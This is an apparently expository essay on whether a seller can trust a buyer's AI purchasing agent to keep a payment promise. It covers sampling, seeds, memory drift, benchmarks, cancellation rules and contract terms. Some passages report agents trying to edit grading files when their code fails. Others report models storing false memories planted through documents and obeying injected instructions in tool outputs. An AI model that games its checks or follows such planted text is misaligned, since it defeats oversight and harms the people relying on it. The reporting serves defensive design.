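With a failure rate of 0.1%, each seller has a 99.9% chance of being paid, far above the 80% a seller needs. Across 1,000 promises, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, and the chance of two or more is 26%. A large buyer could therefore give every seller a high chance of payment and still expect to break a promise to one of them.

The chance of failure also grows with the number of steps needed to keep a single promise. If a payment takes ten steps and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time, the chance of payment is about 82%. At 97% per step it is about 74%, which is too low for the seller to ship.

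These figures assume that failures are independent. If many suppliers use an invoice format that the model handles badly, the average failure rate might still be one in 1,000, but dozens of suppliers could go unpaid on the same Friday.

In practice, agents' failures cluster in particular tasks. For *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) had 18 models attempt each of 507 simulated business workflows 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of its attempts, and in 47.5% of workflows it succeeded all 20 times. If it had the same 66.5% chance of success on every attempt at every workflow, it would have succeeded all 20 times in only about 0.03% of them. Opus 5 therefore handles some workflows almost perfectly and does much worse on others.

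Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7% of its attempts, but its result varied from run to run in more than three quarters of the workflows. It completed 89.4% of workflows at least once and only 10.9% every time. A seller would need to know how often an agent fails at payments like this one, and an average over different tasks does not show that.

One past success is also weak evidence that an agent will succeed reliably. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent using Claude Sonnet passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs, but passed only 12 of them every time. Counting only the most common of five answers, as *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* did, can also hide occasional failures. If an agent breaks a promise in 30% of draws, a broken promise would be the most common answer in only 16% of five-draw samples.

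Retries improve an agent's odds of success only while its actions have had no outside effects. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) gave each model five attempts at every task. The models scored between 85% and 92% when the best of the five attempts counted, and between 42% and 86% when all five had to succeed. *APIFlow-Bench* points out that an agent whose tool calls have real effects can't retry without consequences. A scaffold can discard a draft and query the model again, but it can't take back an email that has already offered the seller $43,000.

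### Redrawing until the agent refuses

The buyer runs the agent, so it can rerun the agent privately with different seeds, delete the runs that would have led to payment, and act on the first refusal. If each run has a 5% chance of producing a refusal that saves the buyer money, the chance of at least one refusal in 20 runs is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

After four draws, the chance that the agent says to pay every time is still 81%, but after five it is 77%, too low for shipping to make sense for the seller. The buyer would still be using the disclosed weights, prompt and scaffold, and the log of the final run would be genuine.

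Setting the temperature to 0 limits this trick but doesn't prevent it. On an ordinary server, the buyer could repeat the request under different loads or on different chips and hope for a rare answer, like the eight in 1,000 that contained "New York City". Redrawing can also happen without bad intent, for example when a scaffold restarts the agent after a lost connection.

Having the buyer announce a seed on Monday is also not enough if the buyer can still influence Friday's context. The buyer can add a space to the prompt or wait a minute for a new timestamp, and see what the announced seed produces. Each change works like a new draw. The seller needs a seed that the buyer can't choose and that nobody knows until the other inputs are fixed.

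### Randomness that neither side controls

Two parties who do not trust each other can create a seed together. On Friday, once they have fixed the agent's inputs, they follow four steps:

1. The buyer picks a long random number and sends the seller its hash.
2. The seller picks another random number and sends it to the buyer.
3. The buyer reveals its number, and the seller checks it against the hash.
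4. Both combine the two numbers by an agreed formula, and the result is the seed.

The buyer can't change its number after seeing the seller's, because the hash would no longer match. The seller has to choose without knowing the buyer's number, since the hash does not reveal it. However, after the second step the buyer can work out the seed before the seller does, and may go silent if it dislikes the result, so the agreement should treat silence as a failure to pay.

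A public randomness beacon, a service that publishes a new random number at regular intervals, avoids the exchange of messages. The parties could agree on Monday to fix all inputs by 2:55 p.m. on Friday and use the number published at 3 p.m. Anyone could look up the number afterwards. Both sides would have to trust that the beacon's operator had not chosen the number or leaked it early.

In either case, the seed determines the outcome only if the computation is repeatable. Seed-synchronised checking can test whether the buyer used the agreed seed if the kernels are batch-invariant and the hardware and software match. Otherwise, the buyer could blame a different result on rounding.

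#### Commitments that should be random

Sometimes both sides want an outcome that nobody can predict. Suppose a supplier sends crates to a buyer every week, and the buyer promises to open only one in ten, chosen at random. If the supplier saves $200 by underfilling a crate but pays a $3,000 penalty when caught, the average penalty is $300 per underfilled crate, which is more than it saves. If it could predict which crates the buyer would open, it could safely underfill the others. The supplier wants to know that the buyer is not opening every crate or picking the suspicious ones. Using a shared seed drawn after the truck is loaded to choose the crates protects both of them.

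If an agent has to open one crate in ten at random, ordinary code should choose which ones. A language model instructed to make the choice itself may open crates at a quite different rate. At temperature 0 on a deterministic server, it would always give the same answer in the same context, so if the context were identical for every crate, it might never open one.

### Repeatable but wrong

Lowering the temperature makes an agent more reliable only if its preferred option is the right one. If we swap the two scores in the first example, so that "break" has 2 and "keep" has 0, the chance of a broken promise rises from 73% at temperature 2 to 100% at temperature 0. The agent is then perfectly repeatable, but it breaks its promise every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures outcome consistency by whether an agent always succeeds or always fails at the same task.

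Experiments also show that an agent can become more consistent without becoming much more successful. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' scaffolds, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at temperature 0. Devstral-2 did about equally well at both of its temperature settings. When Bellibatlu and colleagues lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0.05, their agents' orders became more consistent, but the Llama model's success rate rose only from 18% to 22%, and the other model's stayed at about 30%. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), 11 of 13 agents failed at least one of three attempts at every task of one type, and their failures tended to recur.

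Repeatability still helps a seller who can test the agent, because one run is enough to find a failure that happens every time. The seller would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 5% of runs. But a single test covers only one context. A deterministic agent that pays when the rival quotes $45,000 might refuse every time the quote is $42,000.

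## Memory and tool outputs that arrive after the promise

An agent's memory can keep changing from Monday to Friday while its weights, prompt, code and sampling settings stay fixed, because each new email, quote and stock report can add to it. A seller who tests the agent on Monday with a rival quote of $42,000 may see it pay, but on Friday the agent would read the same quote alongside four days of new text, which could change its response.

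### How agents store and find information

The simplest memory is the conversation history, which the scaffold shortens when it gets too long. A summary of Monday's emails might keep "1,000 units agreed at $50,000, payment on delivery" and omit "whatever price other sellers then offer". The summary would be accurate but lack the clause that matters most if a cheaper quote arrives. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), a paper on memory for coding agents, reports finding no earlier measurement of what survives such a forced summary.

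Information that has to last longer goes into notes or a database. In some agents the model decides what to save and calls a memory tool. In others, a separate program reads the conversation and saves what looks useful. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to retrieve saved memories. The scaffold can put every memory into the context, have a second model choose the relevant ones, or search for those most similar to the new message.

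A similarity search turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that texts about similar subjects get similar numbers. It usually compares two embeddings *a* and *b* by the angle between them,

sim(*a*, *b*) = *a* · *b* / (|*a*| |*b*|),

and retrieves the few notes with the highest scores. Suppose Friday's message reads "Dock 4: pallets from truck 17 checked in". A note about dock hours might score 0.62, one about pallet returns 0.58 and one about an earlier delay to truck 17 0.55. The promise, which mentions none of these things, scores 0.41. If the scaffold retrieves three notes, the model decides what to do without ever seeing the promise.

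Some agents also write rules and skills for themselves. A skill is a procedure or short program that the agent works out once and saves. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses feedback on finished tasks to write a list of checks, which it consults before later decisions.

### Why Monday's inspection goes out of date

With the weights, prompt, scaffold and sampling fixed at *w*, *s*, *c* and *r*, the agent's policy for responding to outside inputs is

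π_M(*o*) = F(*w*, *s*, *c*, *r*, M, *o*).

The function F is the same on both days, but the policy π_M changes whenever M does. Each new input *o*ₜ updates the memory by some rule *u*, so that

Mₜ₊₁ = *u*(Mₜ, *o*ₜ).

Friday's memory is therefore the result of applying *u* to every message since Monday, in order. A seller with a perfect copy of Monday's agent could not work out Friday's policy without those messages, some of which come from the seller's rivals.

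The change can matter even if nobody interferes. Suppose another supplier delivers 80 damaged units on Wednesday, and the agent saves a sensible rule for itself: "Inspect every delivery for two business days before paying." When the 1,000 units arrive on Friday, the agent follows its rule and pays the seller on Tuesday instead of the same day.

### Promises the agent does not recall

Prospective memory is psychologists' term for remembering to do something at a later time or event. Unlike answering a question about the past, it requires remembering without being asked. Liu and Gabriel (2026) tested it in *PM-Bench* by adapting Virtual Week, a board game that psychologists use to study the effects of ageing.

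The agent lives through a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step it chooses an everyday activity, such as pouring coffee, and decides whether any of its 81 deferred tasks is now due. The menu of actions also includes lures, which are never due. Some information, such as the time or new email, stays hidden unless the agent looks it up. The score, called Set-F1, is

2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts tasks done at the right step, FP counts actions that were not due and FN counts due tasks the agent missed. An agent that does 60 of the 81 tasks on time and takes 20 wrong actions scores 120/161, or about 75%.

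Liu and Gabriel ran eight models in eight setups. The table gives averages for five of these setups, except in the last column, which gives the total number of wrong actions by all eight models.

| Setup | Score | Tasks carried over from an earlier day | Wrong actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 60.0% | 44.6% | 199 |
| To-do list | 62.8% | 37.5% | 134 |
| Reminders the agent can switch on | 65.1% | 50.0% | 178 |
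| Reminders every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 35.7% | 489 |
| Coordinator with three helper agents | 45.2% | 10.7% | 273 |

The 65.1% that the abstract gives as the score of a GPT-5.4 agent is the average over all eight models. GPT-5.4 itself scored 79.1% in that setup. Each model had only seven tasks carried over from an earlier day, so the gap between 44.6% and 50.0% on those tasks is three tasks out of 56. Still, a promise made on Monday for Friday is a task of this kind, and no setup scored above 50% on them.

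The hardest tasks were those in which the agent had to check something other than the clock to know when to act. No setup completed more than 16.7% of them. More checking did not solve the problem. The helper agents made 1,661 lookups, compared with 106 for the agents with no help, but completed only 5% of these tasks. The seller should therefore have the warehouse system message the agent about the delivery, rather than rely on the agent to remember to check.

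A better memory system helps. Bei and colleagues keep pending intentions in a separate store, each with its goal, its condition and the messages that support it. When something new arrives, the model decides whether to act on each relevant intention, look for more information or wait. An intention stays in the store until the agent acts on it or somebody withdraws it. On the same simulated week, an ordinary similarity search raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 52% to 66%. The separate store raised it to 76%, which means the agent still missed about a quarter of its tasks.

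#### Knowing the answer without acting on it

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates recall from action more directly. A user mentions a fact early in a chat, for example that a cello is in the boot of the taxi. After some unrelated conversation, the user writes "I've arrived", and the model should remind them about the cello. The benchmark has 1,265 such tasks, plus 440 questions that only ask for the fact.

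When the researchers asked GPT-4o for the fact directly, it was right at least 98% of the time, even with 100,000 tokens of conversation. It brought up the fact unprompted over 90% of the time when there was almost no other text, but under 40% of the time at that length. If a seller writes on Thursday to ask whether the agent remembers the agreement, the agent may answer perfectly, but that is little evidence that it will act on the agreement unprompted on Friday.

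Two findings suggest that an agent may be more likely to keep its promise to the seller. With 40,000 tokens of context, GPT-4.1 gave 31.5% of the due reminders in one category when the user had only mentioned the fact, but 80.6% when the user had explicitly asked for a reminder. A promise is similarly explicit. Models also did well when the trigger repeated words from an earlier rule, with GPT-4o still right about 90% of the time at 100,000 tokens. That would help here if the warehouse report repeated the promise's wording, as in "1,000 units arrived", rather than using different words, such as "truck 17 checked in".

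GPT-4.1's reminder rate fell from 80.6% to 40.7% when the triggering message also contained an unrelated request. A delivery report that also tells the agent to update the stock list could have the same effect. When Zhang and colleagues inserted competition maths problems before the trigger, a Qwen3 reasoning model gave about 76% of the reminders after short solutions and about 40% after solutions of roughly 50,000 tokens.

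GPT-5.2, the newest model in the test, gave 92.6% of the due reminders at 40,000 tokens when it reasoned at length. But it also gave a reminder in about 60% of the cases where the user had already dealt with the problem. The benchmark tests reminders about a user's affairs, not promises the agent made itself, so these rates are only a rough guide to whether an agent would pay.

GPT-4.1 scored 60.0% overall with the full conversation in its context, but only 51.6% when it relied on passages retrieved by similarity search. In three of the benchmark's five categories, more than 94% of triggers shared no significant word with the fact the model needed to recall. A system that kept important facts permanently in the prompt scored 62.3%, slightly higher than GPT-4.1 with the full conversation.

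*Delivery, Not Storage* proposes attaching a condition to each note and having ordinary code check it. The buyer could store the promise with the condition "a delivery from this seller arrives". The scaffold would then show the promise to the model on Friday however the warehouse words its report, though the model would still have to decide to pay. *Memory That Looks Forward* (2026) adds that a memory system should mark a settled commitment as no longer active instead of deleting it. The agent then stops acting on the commitment but can still look it up, which would help if the seller later disputed the payment.

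### Promises that somebody else cancels

An agent may remember its promise and still drop it because somebody told it to. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise*, an assistant in a scripted workplace chat promises a colleague, Alice, that it will do something once a condition is met, such as book a room when the agenda is final. Somebody then cancels the request. Under the study's rule, only Alice, a person she names or a person the operator's policy authorises can release the assistant from its promise, so Alice's manager cannot do so by default.

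An agent can break the rule by dropping the promise at the request of someone with no right to cancel it, or by carrying it out after Alice has cancelled. Without a policy on cancellations, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs after a colleague's direct request and in 97% after the manager's. GPT-6.1 Sol dropped it in 83% and 100% of runs, respectively. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B carried out the promise in 69% of runs after Alice had cancelled it. It typically acknowledged the cancellation, then acted anyway a few turns later.

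When the prompt included a paragraph about who may cancel a promise, the two larger models checked with Alice instead. The share of cases they handled correctly rose from 35% to 63% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 50% to 81% for Sol. The smaller models still acted on cancelled promises because they lost track of what had happened.

The study then gave five models a commitment ledger, a list in which the agent records each promise, its recipient and its status (open, released or done). The agent updates the list itself and sees it again after every message.

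| Model | Carried out a cancelled promise: no ledger → ledger | Recorded an invalid cancellation: ledger alone → ledger and policy | Correct overall: policy alone → ledger and policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% → 6% | 67% → 46% | 44% → 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% → 0% | 77% → 1% | 63% → 73% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 53% → 4% | 84% → 14% | 59% → 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% → 24% | 85% → 68% | 35% → 40% |
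| GPT-6 Luna | 21% → 0% | 42% → 0% | 49% → 83% |

The ledger nearly eliminated the second kind of failure in four of the five models. But on its own it made the first kind worse, because the agents recorded invalid cancellations as valid and then followed those records. Adding the policy corrected most of this in three models. Combining the two clearly improved overall accuracy only for GPT-6 Luna, since the margins of error overlap for the other models.

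A ledger that records only the promise and the person it is for can make an agent's behaviour worse. When the researchers gave Gemma a ledger like this, it carried out cancelled promises in 74% of runs, up from 53%, because the ledger still showed them as open.

Models also dropped promises that nobody had cancelled in 8% to 64% of runs without a policy. Part of this came from one badly specified task, in which some models asked for missing text instead of acting. The chats were synthetic and only Alice could reply, so the rates might be quite different in a real office.

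The study's rule needs one change for a promise between two firms. It lets the operator's policy authorise people to cancel, so a buyer could write a policy that lets its purchasing manager release the agent from any promise. The agent could then drop the deal within its rules, without the seller's agreement. To protect the seller, the policy has to let only the seller cancel.

A similar conflict arises if the agent loses its permission to act. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that an action authorised last week may no longer be allowed today, and that benchmarks rarely test whether agents notice. If the buyer's finance department freezes spending on Thursday, a careful agent will refuse to pay on Friday. The refusal is correct from the buyer's point of view, but the seller has already shipped the goods and doesn't get paid.

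### Text that outsiders plant

Other people's text can also change the agent's behaviour without mentioning the promise. Pulipaka and colleagues studied false memories that an outsider plants through a document the assistant reads, such as a web page or a shared file. The outsider never accesses the memory store directly and is absent when the memory takes effect. For example, a rival's brochure might plant a false memory that the buyer always waits 30 days before paying a new supplier.

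The researchers tested the stages separately. The table shows their results for false memories meant to change an agent's actions. The last two columns cover later requests on a related subject.

| Model | Stored, when the model saves memories | Stored, when a separate program saves them | Retrieved later | Acted on once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 61.5% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 46.5% | 96% | 79% |
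| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 5.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 59.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 65.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 82.5% | 95% | 80% |

The false memory does damage only if every stage succeeds. For GPT-5.5 with a separate saving program, the three rates multiply to about 35% (0.465 × 0.96 × 0.79). Pulipaka and colleagues put the combined rate at 3% to 66%, depending on the model.

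The choice of model matters, since Claude rarely stored these memories, although it did store 64.2% of false memories about a user's preferences and beliefs. The scaffold matters too. GPT-5.5 was far more resistant when the researchers ran it with the memory tools and document format of a Claude-style or Gemini-style assistant.

A planted memory is hard to find by testing the agent. On requests about unrelated subjects, the system retrieved it only 13% to 18% of the time, and even then the models seldom acted on it. A seller who tested the agent on Monday with a few general questions would probably see nothing wrong.

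Instructions telling the model to distrust outside text worked very well for some models and poorly for others. One such defence cut the rate at which Kimi K2.6 stored false preferences and beliefs to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% when the attacker adapted to the defence. Claude and Gemini stored none under the same adapted attack.

#### Instructions in tool outputs

The storing rates also measure a more general weakness, which is how often a model obeys an instruction that an outsider has hidden in a document. When a tool opens an attachment or fetches a web page, its output can contain such an instruction, and an agent could act on it immediately without saving anything. Saving a note is a minor action, though, and models may be more careful when money is involved. In the small test of a returns agent described earlier, three Claude models ignored a planted note about a refund in all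 18 runs, but the test was too small to rule out a failure rate of several percent.

### Wrong facts from tools

The buyer's promise to pay depends on whether 1,000 units have arrived, which the agent can learn only from a tool or a person. If the warehouse system shows 900 because somebody forgot to scan a pallet, a faithful agent will not pay, and so will break the promise in good faith. Inspecting its weights, prompt or memory would not have revealed the problem.

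The seller can include this risk in its estimate. If the agent pays 95% of the time when it sees a complete delivery, and the warehouse system misses 2% of complete deliveries, the chance of payment is 0.95 × 0.98, or about 93%. That chance stays above the 80% the seller needs as long as the system misses fewer than about 16% of complete deliveries.

A second source, such as the carrier's delivery record, can reduce the risk. Suppose each record independently misses 2% of complete deliveries and wrongly confirms 1% of incomplete ones. If the agent pays when either record confirms delivery, it misses 0.04% of complete deliveries but wrongly pays for about 2% of incomplete ones. If it needs both, it wrongly pays for 0.01% but misses about 4%. The seller will want the first rule and the buyer the second, so they should agree on one before the goods leave.

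They could also promise payment "when the carrier records 1,000 units" instead of "when 1,000 units arrive". Both sides can then check whether the condition was met. But the seller takes on the risk that the record is wrong, and should be wary of a record the buyer controls, because the buyer's warehouse could report 900 units whenever the buyer got a cheaper quote.

Agents also accept facts from people without checking them. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise*, a colleague sometimes claimed that the promised action had become impossible, for instance because the room was closed. The agent had a tool for checking this. Without a policy on cancellations, four of the six models used the tool in at most 35% of runs, and GPT-6.1 Sol used it most often, in 65%. An emailed claim that the truck was 100 units short might therefore be enough to stop the payment.

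### What the seller's own messages can do

The seller's emails are also inputs, so the seller can change the agent's behaviour. As the party owed the money, it is entitled to postpone the payment or cancel the deal, but it can also change the agent's behaviour accidentally. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise* counts a hint from the person owed, such as a remark that the room probably won't be necessary, as a valid cancellation. If somebody in the seller's accounts office writes "no rush on the invoice", an agent following the same rule could treat the same-day deadline as waived.

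A seller can also try to talk the agent into better terms, such as half the money in advance. The same paper cites work by Li and Shi (2026) in which agents acting for one party gave in to the other side. A buyer worried about this might forbid the agent to change agreed terms without a person's approval. That would also protect the seller, because the agent could no longer reopen the price on Friday by itself. But harmless changes, such as delivery to a different gate, would have to wait for approval too.

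### Letting an agent learn without widening its authority

To buy well, an agent has to remember new information, such as that a truck is late or a supplier has changed banks. In *Governed Individuation*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose letting the agent learn freely while keeping what it is allowed to do fixed.

The operator writes down the agent's mandate, its forbidden actions and the limit of its authority. The system hashes this document and checks the hash each time the agent starts. Memory, skills and even weights can change without affecting the hash. Before any action runs, a separate gate works out what the action would do and allows it only if the effect falls within the limit. The agent cannot edit the document or the gate. Only an update signed by the operator can widen the limit, and that update changes the hash.

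The gate ignores what the agent calls an action. It can also refuse a combination of permitted steps. Reading a password file and sending a message might each be allowed, for example, while sending the password is not. This matters for skills the agent writes itself, which may join harmless steps into a harmful program. Qin and colleagues prove that

P(the agent ever exceeds its authority) ≤ δ_A + δ_impl + δ_hash,

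where δ_A is the chance that the gate misjudges an effect, δ_impl the chance that something bypasses the gate, and δ_hash the chance that somebody substitutes another document behind the same hash or forges a signature. None of these terms depends on what the agent has learned, even if it has taught itself a completely mistaken rule.

The researchers tested the idea on two small models, with about 7 billion parameters each, that had to repair faulty code. When the agents were repeatedly told that their code was failing, one tried to edit the grading file in 27% of runs and the other in 31%, but the gate blocked every attempt. On its worst task, each model tried to edit the file in all 12 runs.

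How well this works depends on the gate. In 32 attempts at forbidden actions, a gate that looked only for forbidden names let through 75%, while one that also traced which files a program opened while running let through none. Qin and colleagues do not claim to have a reliable gate for agents that can run any code.

The gate cannot make the agent pay, and the agent may have the authority either to pay on Friday or to wait until Tuesday. The buyer could make the limit more useful by forbidding the agent to spend the $50,000 on anything else or to reopen an agreed price. The seller could then tell from an unchanged hash that those restrictions still applied, provided the agent was really running behind the gate. The hash would not reflect the inspection rule the agent wrote for itself on Wednesday.

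### Measuring whether an agent is still the same

If an agent's memory is going to change anyway, the seller might settle for measuring how much the agent has changed. Perrier and Bennett propose five measures. Identifiability is how often copies of an agent describe themselves the same way. Continuity is the share of questions about earlier steps that the agent answers correctly. Consistency is how often it gives matching answers to the same question in different words. Persistence is how closely its descriptions of its identity and goals match from one session to the next. Recovery is how far it returns to its original state after someone misleads and then corrects it.

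Persistence is closest to what the seller wants to know. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the score is the average over successive sessions of

1 − *d*(Fₜ, Fₜ₊₁) / *d*_max,

where Fₜ is the agent's description of itself in session *t*, *d* is the distance between two descriptions, and *d*_max is the largest distance between any two of them.

Dividing by the largest observed distance can make the score misleading. If the seller compares only Monday with Friday, the only distance is also the largest, so the score is about zero whether the agent has changed completely or altered one word. With many sessions, the score can be too high. An agent that drifts steadily in one direction over 11 sessions moves a tenth of the total distance from each session to the next and scores 0.9, even though it ends up far from where it began.

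Perrier and Bennett tested their measures on agents using GPT-4o-mini. Each score in the main results was either 0 or 1, so the findings are only illustrative. Identifiability was 0 in all five experiments because the agents did not reliably state their assigned name and role. In the persistence experiment, the agent scored perfectly both with and without a memory that retrieved stored text, but it made worse plans with the memory. An agent can therefore describe itself the same way in two sessions and behave differently.

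The seller would learn more by testing the behaviour it cares about. It could run one copy of the agent with Monday's memory and another with Friday's, and give both the same 100 simulated deliveries with a range of rival quotes. If the first copy paid in 95 cases and the second in 76, the agent would have changed in a way that matters, even if both copies described themselves similarly.

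## What a counterparty would have to pin down

Comparing Monday's agent with Friday's could show the seller that something had changed, but by then the goods would be in the buyer's warehouse. Before the goods ship, the two sides need to agree which parts of the agent may change, in terms precise enough to test the agent against.

### Writing the promise down

The agent's email doesn't give an hour for the delivery, name anyone who counts the units or explain who can call off the deal. A fuller version might read:

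> If the carrier's tracking system records delivery of at least 1,000 units at the buyer's warehouse by 5 p.m. on Friday, the buyer will send $50,000 to the seller's bank account by midnight, whatever price any other seller offers. Only the seller's finance director can release the buyer or extend the deadline, and only in a signed message. The carrier's record settles any dispute about delivery, and the bank's record settles any dispute about payment. Claims for damaged units do not delay the payment.

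This version specifies the trigger, the action, the deadline, the person who can release the buyer and the evidence that settles a dispute. It also covers the truck that reaches the gate at 11 p.m. with 12 broken units. The promise doesn't apply because the truck is too late, so the two sides have to negotiate. If the same truck arrived at 4 p.m., the buyer would pay in full that day and claim for the 12 units afterwards.

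The trigger now depends on a live data feed. The United Nations commission on trade law (UNCITRAL, 2025) has published a model law on automated contracting, which has force only in countries that enact it. Under the model law, a contract is not invalid merely because its terms are in computer code or draw on a data source that keeps changing. The tracking system, and even a payment program, could therefore be part of the agreement.

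### Four treatments

The seller can now go through the inputs to F and choose a treatment for each. The buyer can pin an input at a disclosed value, restrict it to an allowed set, log it for later checking, or show that the agent keeps the promise whatever value the input takes. Suppose the buyer pins the weights, prompt and scaffold at *w*, *s* and *c*, and restricts the sampling settings and memory to the sets A_R and A_M. Its claim is then

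P(F(*w*, *s*, *c*, R, M, *o*) = pay) ≥ 0.99

for all settings in A_R, all memories in A_M and every outside input *o* in which 1,000 units have arrived on time. The probability is over the random draws.

Pinning works well for files the buyer holds, since the buyer can send the seller their hashes. A buyer that rents its model depends on the provider to pin it. A hash keeps a text private only if the text is hard to guess. A seller who knew everything in the prompt except the buyer's highest price could hash 10,000 versions, one for each plausible price, to see which one matched. The buyer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it.

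The main drawback of pinning is that it blocks updates. If the pin lasts until Friday and somebody finds a security hole in the scaffold on Wednesday, the buyer has to break the pin or leave the hole open until then, perhaps with $50,000 at stake.

Restricting a component leaves room for such fixes, but gives the seller more to check. Two models, three scaffold versions and four sets of tools make 24 combinations. If each needs the 59 runs that would probably expose a 5% failure rate, the seller has to do 1,416 runs.

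A restriction can also leave the buyer worse off. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, treat the choice of an agent's model, prompt and tools as a game between the firms that deploy agents. In their example, two firms bargain through agents, and one firm can add a tool that looks up market prices. If each firm does what is best for itself, both earn 3.90. If a platform bans the tool, the firm that loses it earns 3.85 and the other earns 4.62, which raises the total from 7.80 to 8.47. A buyer in the first firm's position might reasonably ask for a discount. Madmon and Tennenholtz add that a platform can enforce a ban only where it controls the tools, and that banning legitimate tools may encourage people to get around the rules.

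A log burdens the buyer less, because the buyer can install updates as usual and keep the records private unless there is a dispute. But the seller learns about a harmful change only after shipping, so a log protects the seller only if somebody can later make the buyer pay. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* describes a protocol that records the terms a merchant offered and what the agent agreed to, and stops high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. Such a record could prove what the buyer's agent promised, but it would not on its own show which prompt the agent was using a few days later.

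If the promise must hold for every value of a component, the buyer need not disclose the value and can change the component at any time. The words "whatever price any other seller offers" already require this, and no other treatment suits inputs that neither side controls. If a model makes the decision, however, tests can cover only a sample of the possible values. A payment program that ignores the model's output does not have this problem.

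*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) lets parties accept only systems on a named list, any system that meets a technical specification, any that meets functional requirements, or any suitable system. The European Law Institute has not yet approved the draft. A named list only loosely identifies the system, since one product name can cover many prompts and scaffold versions, so the seller would want the list to include hashes.

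### The buyer's agent, part by part

The table shows one reasonable inventory for the purchasing agent, assuming the model itself decides whether to pay. Precision is the number of digits the computer keeps for each weight. Operators often reduce it to save money. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour when the operator loads it alongside the main file.

| Component | Treatment | What the buyer agrees to | Main cost |
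|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and precision | Pin | A hash of the weights and a stated number format | No better or cheaper model before Friday |
| Adapters | Pin | "None", or a hash of each one | No further fine-tuning |
| Full system prompt | Pin | A hash of all standing text, with fixed rules for inserting details such as the date | No edits, even for other suppliers |
| Scaffold version | Restrict | The current version, or a security fix that passes agreed tests | Every fix needs testing |
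| Tool list and permissions | Restrict | The agent can always pay this seller and cannot spend the $50,000 on anything else | The buyer can't use that money elsewhere |
| Sampling rule and seed source | Pin | A temperature, a top_p value and the first public random number after the inputs are fixed | Needs a server with repeatable results |
| Memory at signing | Pin | A hash of a snapshot that contains the promise | The buyer has to keep the snapshot |
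| Rules for writing to memory | Restrict and log | Only the seller can cancel the promise; the log records all other changes | Some new rules have to wait |
| Sources for delivery | Pin | The carrier's tracking system | Both sides live with the carrier's mistakes |
| Rival quotes and other messages | Hold for every value | Payment in tests with many quotes and false cancellations | Many tests, and no certainty |

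Adapters need their own row because loading one leaves the hash of the main weights unchanged. A buyer could truthfully disclose the model and still run it with an adapter trained to haggle. The scaffold row should also cover any fallback models, or a safety filter could route Friday's decision to a model that nobody inspected.

If every agent in the company shares one prompt, pinning it for one seller's deal would stop the purchasing department from editing the instructions its agents use with every supplier. The buyer could avoid this by giving the deal a separate agent with its own copy of the prompt.

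The list is much shorter if ordinary code makes the payment. The seller then needs to pin down only the payment program, its access to the bank and its source of information about delivery, provided the model cannot alter any of them.

The contract also has to provide for a false entry in the inventory. In Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner's draft, each party warrants that it uses an eligible system and that the settings match the contract. If a party uses another system, the parties can choose between three consequences: the contract does not cover that system's actions, that party is in breach, or that party is bound by the actions and must compensate the other side for any loss. The first option is risky for the seller, because a buyer that secretly swapped agents would take the dispute outside the agreed terms.

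### Why a perfect inventory can still fail

Even if every row of the table is true and the inspected agent would certainly pay, the payment might still not happen. The buyer might have a second agent that spends the $50,000 on Thursday. An employee might switch off the inspected agent or move the money to another account. Somebody might also install a new prompt at one o'clock on Friday, an hour after the hashes were checked.

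The seller cares about whether the money arrives, and the agent's action *a* is only part of what determines that. The outcome can be written as

*y* = G(*a*, *b*),

where *b* is everything the buyer's other agents, programs and employees do. The inventory describes *a* but leaves *b* out. If the inspected agent pays 99% of the time, but there is a 25% chance that something else has emptied the account, the seller's chance of payment is about 74%. That is below the 80% it needs, even though the inspection found nothing wrong.

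#### Exclusive control

The inspected agent must also be the only one that can perform or block the action. For a payment, G(pay, *b*) must deliver the money for every *b* the buyer can choose. The buyer could arrange this by putting $50,000 in a separate account that can pay only this seller, and giving only the inspected agent the credentials.

A promise not to do something needs a different arrangement. If the buyer had promised not to order from a rival before Friday, a second agent might place the order anyway. The seller would need to know that the buyer could place orders only through the inspected agent.

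Giving an agent exclusive control conflicts with the sensible safety rule that people should be able to stop it. If an attacker takes over the purchasing agent on Thursday, the buyer's staff must be able to shut it down. They can keep that power without harming the seller if a shutdown automatically passes the $50,000 to a neutral third party, which pays the seller when the carrier records the delivery.

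#### Change control

The seller also needs to know that no change will take effect before the deadline without notice. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) makes the general point that a check at one moment is incomplete because an agent's configuration can change between its enrolment and its action.

The notice has to arrive while the seller can still act on it. If the truck leaves on Wednesday morning, notice on Tuesday lets the seller keep the goods. Notice on Thursday might let it turn the truck round at some expense, but notice on Friday evening is too late. The buyer should therefore freeze the configuration from the truck's departure until the payment. If an urgent security fix is needed in that period, the buyer could first hand the $50,000 to a third party and then make the update.

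The buyer could also break a promise to give notice, so something other than the buyer's goodwill should enforce it. For example, the update system could require the seller's signature to install anything during the freeze.

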